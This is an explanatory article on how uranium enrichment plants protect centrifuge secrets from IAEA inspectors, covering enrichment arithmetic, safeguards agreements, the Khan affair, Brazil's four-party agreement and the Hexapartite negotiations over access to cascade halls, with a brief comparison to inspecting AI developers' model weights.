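# Protecting Centrifuge Secrets from Nuclear Inspectors: Urenco, Brazil's Resende Plant and the Lessons for AI

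## What does a uranium enrichment plant do, and what in it is secret?

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in natural uranium. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while a bomb usually takes around 90 percent, and the same gas centrifuges can produce both. States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons therefore have to open their enrichment plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under a system called safeguards, IAEA inspectors count, weigh and measure the uranium to check that none of it goes to weapons.

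The owners of the plants, though, keep their centrifuges secret to protect their business, and their governments insist on secrecy to keep other countries from building bombs. An inspector who saw a centrifuge closely enough to understand it could take that knowledge home. Owners, governments and inspectors have worked on this conflict between inspection and secrecy since the early 1980s. Their answers also matter for AI, because anyone inspecting the developers of the most advanced systems would face a similar conflict. Those developers guard their model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up a model) against rivals and foreign governments.

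### Feed, product and tails

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only 0.711 percent of it by weight is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction in a reactor or a bomb. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant separates them by their small difference in weight. It uses uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which is solid at room temperature and turns to gas when heated.

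Urenco's *Annual report and accounts 2025* describes how the largest Western owner of centrifuges enriches uranium. Operators heat containers of UF6 and feed the gas into centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders. The spin forces the heavier uranium-238 towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine produces two streams, one a little enriched and the other a little depleted.

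A single pass through one centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly. Plants therefore pipe centrifuges together into a cascade, in which the enriched stream moves on to the next stage and the depleted stream returns to an earlier one. Plants add stages to reach higher enrichment and run more machines in parallel to produce more material. The enriched gas, called the product, leaves one end of the cascade and solidifies in a cooled cylinder, which staff weigh and check. The depleted remainder, called the tails, collects in other cylinders, and some of it goes through the plant again when prices make that worthwhile.

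For accounting purposes, a plant has one input, the feed, and two outputs, the product and the tails. All three are moved in cylinders. All the secret machinery is in the cascade hall, between the input and the outputs.

### The arithmetic of one year

Two equations describe everything that should pass through. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), a class handout, gives them in the usual notation, where F, P and W are the masses of uranium in feed, product and tails, and xF, xP and xW are the shares of uranium-235 in each:

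F = P + W

F × xF = P × xP + W × xW

The first line covers all the uranium and the second only the uranium-235. Together they fix how much feed a kilogram of product needs:

F / P = (xP − xW) / (xF − xW)

Neither equation measures effort, and for that the industry uses the separative work unit, or SWU. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory*, the idea goes back to the physicist Paul Dirac, who in 1941 assigned a "value" to a gas according to its composition. Separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

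S = P × V(xP) + W × V(xW) − F × V(xF), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The "value" V of a kilogram of uranium is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. It is unrelated to price. A kilogram of reactor fuel at 4 percent (V = 2.92) therefore has less value than a kilogram of natural uranium (V = 4.87), and the gain in total value from enrichment comes from the large mass of tails. An SWU has the unit of a kilogram, though it isn't a kilogram of any material. It is useful because, as the MIT handout explains, separative work is proportional to the flow inside an ideal cascade, and hence to the equipment and energy that the job takes.

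Take a plant that can do 100,000 SWU a year. It receives natural uranium at 0.711 percent, makes product at 4 percent and leaves tails at 0.3 percent. Each kilogram of product then needs 0.037 / 0.00411, or 9.0 kilograms of feed, and leaves 8.0 kilograms of tails. The separative work is 2.92 + (8.0 × 5.77) − (9.0 × 4.87), which comes to 5.28 SWU before rounding the inputs. Dividing 100,000 by 5.28 gives the year's output:

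| Stream | Uranium (tonnes) | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 171 | 0.711% | 1,213 |
| Product | 19 | 4% | 758 |
| Tails | 152 | 0.3% | 455 |

More than a third of the uranium-235 stays in the tails, an amount the operator chooses. With tails at 0.2 percent, the same plant would need only 7.4 kilograms of feed per kilogram of product but 6.5 SWU, so it would produce about 15 tonnes instead of 19. Operators adjust the tails level as the prices of uranium and enrichment change, so two plants of equal capacity can have rather different material accounts even when both operators are honest.

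A plant of this size is small. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026), Urenco's site at Eunice, New Mexico, had a capacity of 4.9 million SWU a year in 2023, which is nearly fifty times as much. Each year the small plant receives roughly twenty of the industry's large cylinders of feed and ships about a dozen of the smaller product cylinders.

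### Why fuel is most of the way to a bomb

The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also enrich uranium to higher levels, because they separate whatever gas they receive. An operator can do this by feeding enriched uranium back in or by connecting the cascades differently. The IAEA classifies uranium enriched to less than 20 percent as low-enriched uranium (LEU) and uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as highly enriched uranium (HEU).

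Reactor fuel is closer to weapons-grade uranium than the percentages suggest, because enrichment means removing uranium-238, and making reactor fuel already removes most of it. Natural uranium contains nearly a thousand atoms of uranium-238 for every 7 of uranium-235. When uranium is enriched to 4 percent uranium-235, as in reactor fuel, about 170 of those uranium-238 atoms remain. At 20 percent, fewer than 30 remain, and at 90 percent, which is weapons grade, less than one.

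According to Boyer (2014), *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, a lecture from Los Alamos National Laboratory, about 63 percent of the separative work needed to take natural uranium to 90 percent enrichment is complete at 3.5 percent, and about 91 percent is complete at 19.75 percent. The 19.75 percent level matters more than it used to because Urenco is moving toward more highly enriched fuel that is still legally LEU. It began making fuel of up to 10 percent at its US site at the end of 2025 and plans to offer up to 19.75 percent from its British site from 2031, because some new reactor designs need it.

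The IAEA measures nuclear material in significant quantities, each being the amount from which it assumes a state could make one bomb. A significant quantity is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for HEU and 75 kilograms for LEU, which needs further enrichment. By Boyer's rule of thumb, making one significant quantity of HEU from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. The small plant in the example does twenty times that work every year. Its ordinary product for the year also contains ten significant quantities of LEU, each of which would fill little more than one product cylinder.

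Centrifuge plants are also harder to monitor than those using the older technology, gaseous diffusion, which pushed the gas through porous barriers. Boyer noted that a centrifuge plant uses about a fiftieth as much electricity, so a hidden one gives off little heat, and that it holds little uranium at any moment, so its operator can switch from LEU to HEU far sooner.

### What the inspectors are looking for

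*International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, a 2019 IAEA guide for plant builders, lists three kinds of cheating that the agency's inspectors must be able to detect in time.

An owner could divert declared uranium by taking some of the feed, product or tails recorded in the books and sending it elsewhere. Inspectors can detect this largely through the two balance equations, because uranium that has left the site will be missing when they weigh and sample the cylinders. The owner is most likely to escape detection by taking so little that the loss is within measurement error.

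The owner could also bring in uranium that nobody has reported, known as undeclared feed, enrich it to the usual level and secretly remove the product. The plant's accounts would still balance, because neither the feed nor the product was ever recorded. The extra LEU would be ordinary reactor fuel, but more than half the work of enriching it to weapons grade would already be done, so a small secret plant elsewhere could finish the job.

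Finally, the owner could use the plant to enrich uranium beyond the declared maximum, in particular to make HEU. This is the shortest way to weapons material, and again the total weight of uranium might not reveal it.

So accounting alone covers only the diversion of declared uranium. To detect the other two, inspectors need to know how the plant's pipes run and whether anyone has added a point where gas can enter or leave. Under the IAEA guide, they look in the cascade hall, the room that holds the centrifuges, for undeclared feed and withdrawal equipment, undocumented pipes leaving the area, and changes to the declared piping.

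### What the owners are protecting

Very little about an enrichment plant as a whole is secret. Urenco publishes its capacity, explains the process to investors and offers a virtual tour. The physics is in textbooks. The owners hide how to build a machine that spins extremely fast for years without breaking: the shape of the rotor, the bearings that hold it, the materials and how to work them. For example, Squassoni and Fite reported in *Brazil as Litmus Test* (2005) that Brazil wanted to cover its centrifuges because it considered their bearing design a significant commercial advantage.

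They also guard the performance of each machine. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that Urenco and its partners began with aluminium and steel machines that did 1 SWU a year or less, and by 2004 had carbon-fibre machines approaching 100. At the mid-2026 spot price of about $200 per SWU, an early machine would earn up to $200 a year and a later one up to $20,000. A competitor who could copy the later machine would save decades of development.

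Withholding a centrifuge's performance from an inspector causes more difficulty than withholding the shape of a bearing. The inspector needs some idea of the output per machine to tell whether the declared production takes up the plant's whole capacity or leaves room for undeclared feed. A hall of a thousand centrifuges could not produce even 200 kilograms of 4 percent fuel in a year at 1 SWU each, but at 100 SWU each it would be the plant of the worked example. At some plants the IAEA compares the declared flows with the designed SWU capacity, but this comparison is only as reliable as the capacity figure.

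Urenco is the company with the most to protect, and its structure shows that the secrets belong to governments as much as to a business. The United Kingdom, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to develop the gas centrifuge together in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, and Urenco was founded in 1971. Urenco's *GRI Index 2025* lists the British and Dutch governments as owners of a third each, with the German utilities E.ON and RWE sharing the rest. The company runs plants at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands, Gronau in Germany and Eunice in New Mexico. At the end of 2025 it had more than 2,700 employees and a capacity of 17.2 million SWU a year. Urenco's *Interim Financial Statements* (2026) record orders worth €27.3 billion and plans to add 4.6 million SWU by 2036.

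In 2003 Urenco agreed to share its technology with the French company Areva. The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that a treaty between the four states would accompany the deal because of the proliferation and security risks. Under that treaty (Tractatenblad, the Dutch treaty series, 2005), a separate joint venture develops and manufactures the centrifuges.

### The Khan affair

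One reason for this caution is the case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who in 1972 took a job at FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco. The following details come from *Part 1* (2021) of a series on Khan, which summarises a British government file on the affair. Khan's clearance did not cover secret papers on the centrifuge, but through a misunderstanding FDO gave him such papers to translate. He spent 16 days on documents about the German machine and took work home, where his wife helped. The three governments' commission, which had to approve any outsider's access, knew nothing about it.

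In mid-1975 Khan asked FDO's photographer, Frits Veerman, to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. The Dutch interior ministry memo *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021) records that Veerman told officials this in September 1976. Veerman had already telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously in 1975 to report a foreign colleague, but noticed no response. FDO took Khan off the centrifuge project that year. In December Khan left for Pakistan, and from there he kept asking former colleagues for information.

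It is not certain how much Khan took. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* includes passages from a Dutch government inquiry's 1980 report. The inquiry could not prove conclusively that he had passed on secrets, but it found it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive knowledge through him and saved considerable time. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison. The verdict was overturned on a technicality two years later, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. In 2004 Khan admitted supplying enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

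Writers disagree about who was to blame for the affair. David Albright's *Peddling Peril* (2010) calls it "history's most dangerous act of nuclear espionage", while *Part 1* puts much of the blame on the Netherlands, whose officials and firms gave Khan material he should never have seen. The Dutch foreign minister came close to conceding this in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2004), which said the security rules would have been enough if people had followed them.

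On either reading, the leak came from inside, and no inspector was involved. The affair is therefore good evidence that a centrifuge design can spread and do great harm, and much weaker evidence that inspectors would leak one. But Urenco responded by applying "need to know" more strictly, so that fewer people understood the machines. Visits by officials of an international agency tend to increase that number, however trustworthy each official may be.

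This secrecy may protect less than governments suppose. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, found evidence that even developing countries may now be able to build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge on their own, and that existing technology controls would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes. If Kemp is right, hiding a simple machine from inspectors does little for non-proliferation. The argument is weaker for advanced machines, because a secret plant needs far fewer of them. Making one significant quantity of HEU a year from natural uranium takes about 5,000 centrifuges at 1 SWU per machine, but only about fifty at 100 SWU.

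## What may a plant's owner lawfully keep from inspectors?

A safeguards agreement between the IAEA and the state sets the rules for inspecting an enrichment plant. For states that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons, the agreement is based on a model text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. About a dozen of its 116 paragraphs concern what an owner may withhold.

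The company that owns the plant is not a party to the agreement, so it has to persuade its government to claim any protection on its behalf. In the United States, for example, an owner must justify its request to the nuclear regulator, the NRC, which weighs the owner's competitive position against the country's promise to cooperate with the IAEA.

### What the owner can hold back

Under paragraph 5 of the model agreement, the IAEA must take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" that it learns through safeguards. Apart from summaries that the state agrees to publish, it may share this information only with staff who need it for their duties and with its Board of Governors, on which member states sit. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), a collection of the legal texts, includes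 IAEA rules from the 1960s, before the model agreement, with almost the same wording.

Paragraph 5 protects secrets that inspectors have already learned, while paragraph 8 limits what they learn by allowing the IAEA to ask only for the minimum design information it needs to safeguard the uranium. Paragraph 43 lists what this includes: the plant's purpose, location and nominal capacity, the flow of uranium, the general layout of the important equipment that handles it, and the accounting procedures. The list does not include the shape of a rotor or the design of a bearing.

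Paragraph 43 requires owners to declare a plant's capacity. An inspector who knows the capacity and can count the centrifuges can work out the output of each machine, which is the performance figure that owners guard most closely. If a plant with a capacity of 100,000 SWU a year has 1,000 machines, each does 100 SWU a year. An owner who has declared everything required may therefore still want to stop inspectors from counting the machines.

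When the IAEA does need to see a sensitive drawing, paragraph 8 lets the state insist that inspectors study it on the state's premises. The state need not send a copy to Vienna, as long as inspectors can readily look at the drawing again. According to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), such documents normally stay at the plant under an IAEA seal, so that inspectors can check on a later visit that nobody has swapped them.

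Paragraph 46 lets a state hide part of the process. Safeguards accounting divides a plant into material balance areas, and inspectors must be able to measure all the uranium that enters or leaves each area and, when necessary, establish how much is inside. Under paragraph 46(b)(iv), a state may request a special area around "a process step involving commercially sensitive information". An owner could ask for one around the cascade hall. Inspectors would then measure the feed going in and the product and tails coming out, and allow for any change in the amount of gas inside, without needing to know how the machines separated the uranium.

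This works well against an owner who diverts declared uranium, but it does not reveal undeclared feed, which never appears in the measured flows. The clause also provides only that the parties "may" create a special area, so a state can ask for one but has no clear right to it.

During routine inspections, inspectors may enter only the "strategic points" the parties have agreed for the plant, and may examine its records (paragraph 76(c)). Paragraph 116 defines strategic points as places that together provide the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards. The state can also reject individual inspectors, although the Board may intervene if repeated refusals obstruct inspections (paragraph 9). The state can have its own officials accompany the inspectors it accepts (paragraph 89).

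Paragraph 80 caps the time inspectors spend at a plant. If the plant enriches uranium to no more than 5 percent, the cap is 100 inspector-days a year plus 0.4 days for every "effective kilogram" of throughput, a unit that gives more weight to more highly enriched uranium. The small plant in the worked example ships about 38 effective kilograms a year, so its cap is roughly 115 days. If it enriched uranium above 5 percent, its cap would be at least 450 days.

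The required notice also drops from a week to 24 hours at 5 percent enrichment. A week gives an operator time to disconnect a pipe before inspectors arrive. Paragraph 84 lets the IAEA make some routine inspections unannounced, but only at the agreed strategic points. Short-notice visits to the cascade halls required a separate arrangement, limited frequency unannounced access (LFUA).

### What the IAEA can insist on

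Under paragraph 7, the IAEA checks the state's accounts with "independent measurements and observations." Under paragraph 48, it may also send inspectors to compare the design information with the actual plant.

According to IAEA guidance, inspectors checking a plant's design may need to enter places they would not see on routine inspections, including control rooms, storage rooms and other areas without nuclear material. The IAEA can make these checks at every stage from construction to decommissioning. A cascade hall could therefore be open to a design check even if it is not a strategic point.

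### Why the centrifuge question stays open

The model does not use the word "centrifuge" and refers only to an "isotope separation plant". No paragraph settles whether an inspector must be allowed to see a centrifuge, and each side can make a reasonable case from the text.

An owner could argue that the IAEA is entitled only to the minimum information, and that a special area around the cascades lets inspectors measure the uranium without seeing the machines. The IAEA could answer that the state must declare the general layout of its equipment, that inspectors cannot verify a layout they are not allowed to see, and that they cannot detect every kind of cheating from the accounts alone.

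The IAEA seems to have a stronger case for seeing the pipes than the centrifuges, because the pipes are where inspectors look for signs of cheating, and the shape of a rotor would reveal little about undeclared feed or HEU. But this argument concerns what inspectors need, and the model leaves the parties to agree on how to meet that need.

The state and the IAEA set the inspection rules for each plant in a confidential document called the facility attachment. Paragraph 39 requires them to agree on detailed "Subsidiary Arrangements", which include these attachments. Each attachment names the plant's strategic points, and the parties can change it without amending the agreement itself. Because the attachments are confidential, outsiders can read the general promises about secrecy but usually not the terms that determine what an inspector sees in a particular hall.

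An owner who wants to limit inspectors to a few agreed places has a reason to conclude the attachment early. Until the parties have agreed on strategic points, paragraph 76(a) gives inspectors access to any location where the state's initial report, or the inspections to check it, indicate that there is nuclear material. On a plain reading, this could include a cascade hall with gas in its machines.

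### What managed access adds

In 1997 the IAEA published a model Additional Protocol, which states can sign on top of their safeguards agreement to give inspectors considerably wider access. The text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies collection allows inspectors into any place on a nuclear site, normally at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already there for an inspection or a design check. They may look around, take environmental samples and use radiation detectors. According to the IAEA guidance, looking around includes taking photographs, which an owner of secret machines would probably not want.

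In return, Article 7 says that if the state asks, the two sides must arrange "managed access" to protect commercially sensitive or "proliferation sensitive" information. The second term is the first explicit mention of the governments' own reason for secrecy, since the 1972 model refers only to commercial and industrial secrets and "other confidential information". The state may name in advance the places where it expects to use managed access. One example in the guidance is a route through a building that avoids certain areas but still lets inspectors understand what the building is for.

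Under managed access, a state may influence how inspectors check a location, but the arrangements may not stop the IAEA from doing what it needs to do to provide "credible assurance" that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity there. The 1972 model has no test this clear for its special accounting areas. Even so, Article 7 does not specify who decides when an assurance is credible, and a disagreement would probably go through the dispute procedures of the underlying safeguards agreement.

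At the end of 2025, the protocol was in force in 144 states and for Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Brazil and Argentina had not signed it.

### What applies to Brazil

Brazil's obligations come from an agreement between Brazil, Argentina, the IAEA and ABACC, the agency the two countries set up to inspect each other's nuclear sites. According to NTI, an American non-profit, ABACC runs the countries' common accounting system and carries out its own inspections, while the agreement makes the IAEA responsible for full safeguards in both countries. The parties signed the agreement in December 1991, and it entered into force in March 1994.

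Much of the text follows the 1972 model, but the Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991) contains several changes that matter for secrecy:

| Subject | 1972 model | Four-party agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General aims of safeguards | No mention of secrets (paragraph 4) | The IAEA must be able to do its job, "taking into account" its duty to preserve technological secrets (Article 4) |
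| Special accounting area | For commercially sensitive steps (paragraph 46) | For technologically, industrially or commercially sensitive steps (Article 44) |
| Choice of measurement points | No special rule for sensitive plants | Technological secrets can influence the choice at plants of "particular sensitivity" (Article 44) |
| Where sensitive drawings may stay | The state's premises (paragraph 8) | The state's or ABACC's premises (Article 7) |

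These changes give Brazil a better legal argument for hiding its centrifuges than states with the standard agreement have. One clause includes protecting technological secrets among the aims of safeguards, and another allows those secrets to affect where inspectors measure the uranium. But both clauses require that the IAEA be able to fulfil its obligations, and neither gives secrecy priority. The IAEA keeps its right to make independent measurements and observations (Article 2) and to verify design information (Article 46). Brazil can therefore ask for an arrangement that protects its machines, but it cannot treat them as exempt from safeguards.

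Brazil has no Additional Protocol, so it has no right to managed access under the protocol's Article 7. The parties have to use the four-party agreement and the facility attachment to work out whether and how Brazil may cover equipment.

### When the parties cannot agree

Under the 1972 model, the state and the IAEA first consult each other (paragraph 20). The state may then ask the Board of Governors to consider the question and may take part in the discussion (paragraph 21). If that fails, either side can take most disputes to arbitration (paragraph 22). Each side names one arbitrator, those two choose a chairman, and the tribunal's decision is binding. Brazil's agreement has five arbitrators. The IAEA names two, and Brazil, Argentina and ABACC together name another two. Those four elect the chairman.

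The IAEA may request a special inspection, which can go beyond the agreed strategic points, if it considers the state's information inadequate. It needs the state's agreement to enter additional locations. If the state refuses, the matter can likewise go to the Board or to arbitration.

Under paragraph 18, the Board can call on the state to act without delay, and without waiting for the arbitrators, if it decides that a step is "essential and urgent" for verification. Under paragraph 19, if the Board finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place, it can report the state under the IAEA's Statute, which is how a case reaches the UN Security Council. It must first take account of the assurance that existing safeguards provide and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

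Paragraph 19 is probably the most important limit on what an owner can keep secret. The Board can make its finding without proof that uranium is missing, and the state cannot take that finding to arbitration. A state could have a good argument for every panel and closed door and still face a report because together they left inspectors unable to reach a conclusion.

### How well the IAEA keeps secrets

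These protections help an owner less if the IAEA itself leaks information. The Additional Protocol requires the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure, with rules for handling information, conditions of employment for staff and procedures for dealing with breaches. The Board endorsed such a regime in March 1997 and later adopted a supplement to it. In 2016 the IAEA said it had a comprehensive system of classification and access controls to meet its duties. It cited a document from November 2010 as its latest briefing to the Board on information security. An owner cannot tell from the 2016 statement how often these precautions have failed.

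Iran has complained that the IAEA often fails to protect confidential information. The IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021) reproduces a letter from the Iranian ambassador, Kazem Gharib Abadi, to the agency's head, Rafael Grossi. Gharib Abadi wrote that leaks of confidential information, or unauthorised access to it, had been a critical problem for two decades. He recalled that Iran had complained in September 2005 that Western media always obtained the director general's restricted reports before the Board met. Iran had also asked the IAEA at the time to consider the threat of armed attack on Iranian nuclear sites. Gharib Abadi also objected to the amount of detail in the reports and in technical briefings.

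This is only Iran's side of the story, and Iran has long been in dispute with the IAEA over its nuclear programme. The 2005 complaint was also about leaks of reports that the IAEA had written for its Board, which is different from an inspector passing on a centrifuge design. But it does point to a weakness in paragraph 5, because the IAEA may lawfully give information to the Board, and the governments there can pass it on. Iran's agreement, as the letter notes, lets it keep sensitive design information on its premises. That clause may protect an owner better than any promise of confidentiality, because a drawing kept under seal at the plant cannot leak from an office in Vienna.

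## How did Urenco and the other centrifuge owners agree to let inspectors in?

The 1972 model agreement left each state and the IAEA to work out whether inspectors could enter a cascade hall, which took them more than ten years. Walker (2017) traced the delay through American, British and German government papers in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, and found that states and inspectorates had disagreed most about access to the sensitive parts of a plant.

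### Inspecting from outside

In June 1972 an IAEA working group met in Vienna to discuss how to inspect enrichment plants. Its members assumed that owners would normally refuse entry to the cascades, for commercial or security reasons, so they asked for methods that would work at the boundary of the cascade area.

Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States spent the next three years trying to develop such methods. *Perimeter Safeguards Techniques for Uranium Enrichment Plants* (Fehlau and Chambers, 1981) describes the work, which used the pilot centrifuge plants at Almelo and Capenhurst as its model. Los Alamos staff showed their designs to the three Urenco countries in 1973 and lent enrichment meters to Almelo in October 1974.

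Under the plan, inspectors would check the cylinders, people, vehicles and packages that entered or left the cascade hall, and would not need to know what happened inside. Los Alamos built a doorway monitor that could detect uranium on a person to the standard that national authorities required, and developed portable meters to check the enrichment of uranium in cylinders. Vehicles were harder to check, because the detectors had to stand farther away and a driver could hide uranium behind shielding. The laboratory settled for a monitor at the shipping dock that would detect large amounts of undeclared feed, and suggested that inspectors make random checks by hand.

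Los Alamos investigated seven ways of checking a sealed package for uranium without opening it, but found none satisfactory for a monitor that had to work unattended. Each method either revealed something about the design of the centrifuges or could be defeated by shielding inside the package. One of the seven was radiography, which makes an image of the contents. An image good enough to find uranium hidden among centrifuge parts would presumably show the parts as well. Keeping inspectors out of the hall therefore did not fully protect the secrets, because the machines and their components sometimes have to leave it.

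Even a well-monitored boundary would also have allowed a delay between the production of HEU and its detection. The IAEA aims to detect the production and diversion of one significant quantity of HEU within one month (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009, *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*). But an owner could make HEU inside the hall and store it there until there was enough for a bomb. A monitor at the door might detect the HEU when it was carried out, but by then the owner would already have the material.

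The IAEA tried to inspect the Almelo plant after the agency's safeguards agreement with the Euratom countries came into force. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a collection of interviews from an American national laboratory, a former IAEA official recalls that an inspector asked to enter and was refused. The official says the IAEA could give no assurance from outside that the owner was not diverting uranium or enriching it further than declared. That overstates the problem with diversion, much of which would show up in the uranium accounts. The claim about enrichment is closer to the truth, because inspectors who never entered the hall would have had to largely trust that the cascades were not making HEU.

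### Six governments and two inspectorates

The Hexapartite Safeguards Project, a negotiation that began in November 1980, ended the stalemate. In *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, Menzel, who led the American delegation, counts six "technology holders" among the participants, along with the inspectorates of the IAEA and Euratom. The six were Australia, Japan, the United States, the United Kingdom, West Germany and the Netherlands.

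These governments might have refused even to talk. In the late 1970s the United States had promoted an international review of nuclear fuel technology, and other governments wondered whether its real aim was to stop countries without nuclear weapons from enriching uranium at all. West Germany and Japan also disagreed with the United States about whether safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty should deal with undeclared material.

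The participants never settled that last question. They confined themselves to the narrower question of which technical measures inspectors should use at commercial centrifuge plants under agreements of the 1972 type. This allowed governments to accept the same measures while disagreeing about what safeguards were for. This narrow scope probably also helps explain why the project did not deal with undeclared feed.

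The participants divided the work among teams. Team 3 studied how inspectors could verify a plant's uranium balance. Team 4 studied why inspectors might need to enter the cascade halls, what they could do with different levels of access, and later what they could achieve without any.

### The American list of options

The United States was planning a large centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, and offered it to Team 4 as a worked example. In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) set out to list every practical way of inspecting its cascade halls, from free movement on the floor to no entry. They considered it most important to confirm that the plant could not be making HEU, because neither excess LEU nor declared uranium can go directly into a bomb.

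They decided early on that inspectors should rely mainly on radiation detectors. Inspectors who relied on looking around would have to enter often, and if they could enter often, they would learn more by bringing a detector. That left open which detector to use, where to put it, what it should check and who should handle it.

The five possible places for a detector were the cascade floor, the utility bays at the ends of the building, the crane bays above the machines, the roof, and special ports in the end walls. A detector could serve one of two purposes, showing that there was no HEU or checking the declared amounts of uranium. Five types of fixed detector, with three ways of dividing the handling between inspectors and plant staff, gave 5 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 150 combinations. Seven types of portable detector, with two ways of handling them, gave another 7 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 140.

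Of these 290 combinations, Gordon and colleagues rejected 171 as irrelevant, such as a pipe detector on a roof with no pipes. They judged another 26 impracticable and 9 ineffective. They sorted the remaining 84 by the access each required, which gave 14 preliminary strategies, and then merged the similar ones into eight. Finally they added two strategies that combined fixed and portable detectors, for a total of ten:

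| Where the detectors are | Type of detector | Who installs or uses them | How often inspectors enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade floor and utility bays | Portable | Inspectors | Weekly to monthly |
| Overhead crane | Portable | Inspectors | Weekly to monthly |
| Cascade floor and utility bays | Fixed and portable | Inspectors | Quarterly |
| Crane bays | Fixed and portable | Inspectors | Quarterly |
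| Cascade floor and utility bays | Fixed | Inspectors | Quarterly to annually |
| Crane bays | Fixed | Inspectors | Quarterly to annually |
| Cascade floor and utility bays | Fixed or portable | Plant staff, with devices that confirm the location | Little or no entry |
| Crane bays | Fixed or portable | Plant staff, watched by cameras in the wall ports | Little or no entry |
| Wall ports | Fixed or portable | Inspectors, from outside | Little or no entry |
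| Roof | Fixed or portable | Inspectors, from outside | Little or no entry |

Even under "little or no entry", inspectors might have to go in from time to time to confirm that the strategy's assumptions were still true, and the Americans had not yet worked out how often.

Among the options that kept measurement inside the hall, those that gave the instruments to plant staff protected secrets best. The inspectors would hand over a sealed detector and wait outside while staff carried it to the agreed places. The detector would transmit its readings or store them until staff brought it back. Since no inspector would see the machines, the plant would need hardly any warning of an inspection.

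It was hard to prove that staff had taken the reading in the right place and in the right way. They might hold the detector against a different machine or put shielding around it. Gordon and colleagues considered seals, enclosures that would show tampering, and locator boxes that would exchange encrypted messages with the detector, but they found no feasible way to verify a reading that required the detector to touch a particular centrifuge or pipe. They kept the idea on the cascade floor only for directional detectors used with locator boxes.

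They also rejected two ways of showing inspectors the hall by video. In one, an employee would carry a camera along a route the inspector dictated, while a clock timed the walk between stops. In the other, a cart would carry the camera past coded markers and measure the distance from the turns of its wheels. In both, the plant's staff would have controlled the camera and the recorder, and could have misrepresented where the camera was. Fixed cameras were acceptable because the inspectors would know where each one stood and what area it covered.

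That made the overhead cranes attractive. Each crane moved along a known path, so a few cameras behind ports in the end walls could show staff using a detector on the crane, and a laser could confirm the crane's position. Inspectors could service all of this equipment from outside. Alternatively, an inspector could climb covered stairways to the crane, ride it, and have staff move it wherever they asked. Special handling equipment would then place a detector on a centrifuge, so the inspector would never walk among the machines.

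The study covers a useful range of options but is weak evidence about which would have worked. Gordon and colleagues had not shown that any of the ten would be effective, and some rested on very preliminary calculations. They expected the strategy with the most access, frequent short-notice visits to the floor with portable detectors, to have the best chance of catching misuse but also to pose the greatest risk to the secrets.

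Six of the ten strategies depended on features of the buildings or cascades at the Portsmouth plant in Ohio. One, for example, relied on a crane that could carry an inspector over the machines, so it was of little use to plants without such a crane. This was a serious drawback because the participants wanted common terms for plants in several countries. It may be one reason they eventually chose in-person visits, which any plant could accommodate.

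### The quarrel inside Urenco

The three Urenco governments tried to bring a single position to the project. Walker found that during its first year they had great difficulty reconciling their views on the main issues, that the attempt caused considerable tension, and that it sometimes failed. By late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would carry out a threat to go against their positions and conclude a facility attachment for Almelo alone.

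The consequences would have extended to Britain and Germany, because the three countries shared their centrifuge technology and anything an inspector learned about a machine at Almelo could also be a British and German secret. The IAEA could also have cited the Dutch terms when it negotiated over other plants. In effect, the partner most willing to compromise could have decided how much protection all three received.

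The governments' obligations may explain part of the difference. The Netherlands had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state and had to accept safeguards at Almelo, whereas Britain, a nuclear-weapon state, did not have to accept them at Capenhurst. But West Germany was in the same legal position as the Netherlands and still shared Britain's alarm, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Walker's documents also came from the American, British and German governments, so they show how others saw the Dutch threat. Dutch papers might well give a different account of how serious it was.

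Walker accepts that one can blame the partnership for delaying an agreement on Almelo. But he finds it a stronger argument that joint ownership of enrichment was itself good for non-proliferation and, together with the limited access the project worked out, did more for it than anything the Dutch could have negotiated alone. Nobody can test that comparison, because the Dutch never made a separate agreement. The argument about shared secrets supports part of it, though, since a Dutch agreement that Britain and West Germany rejected would have strained the partnership.

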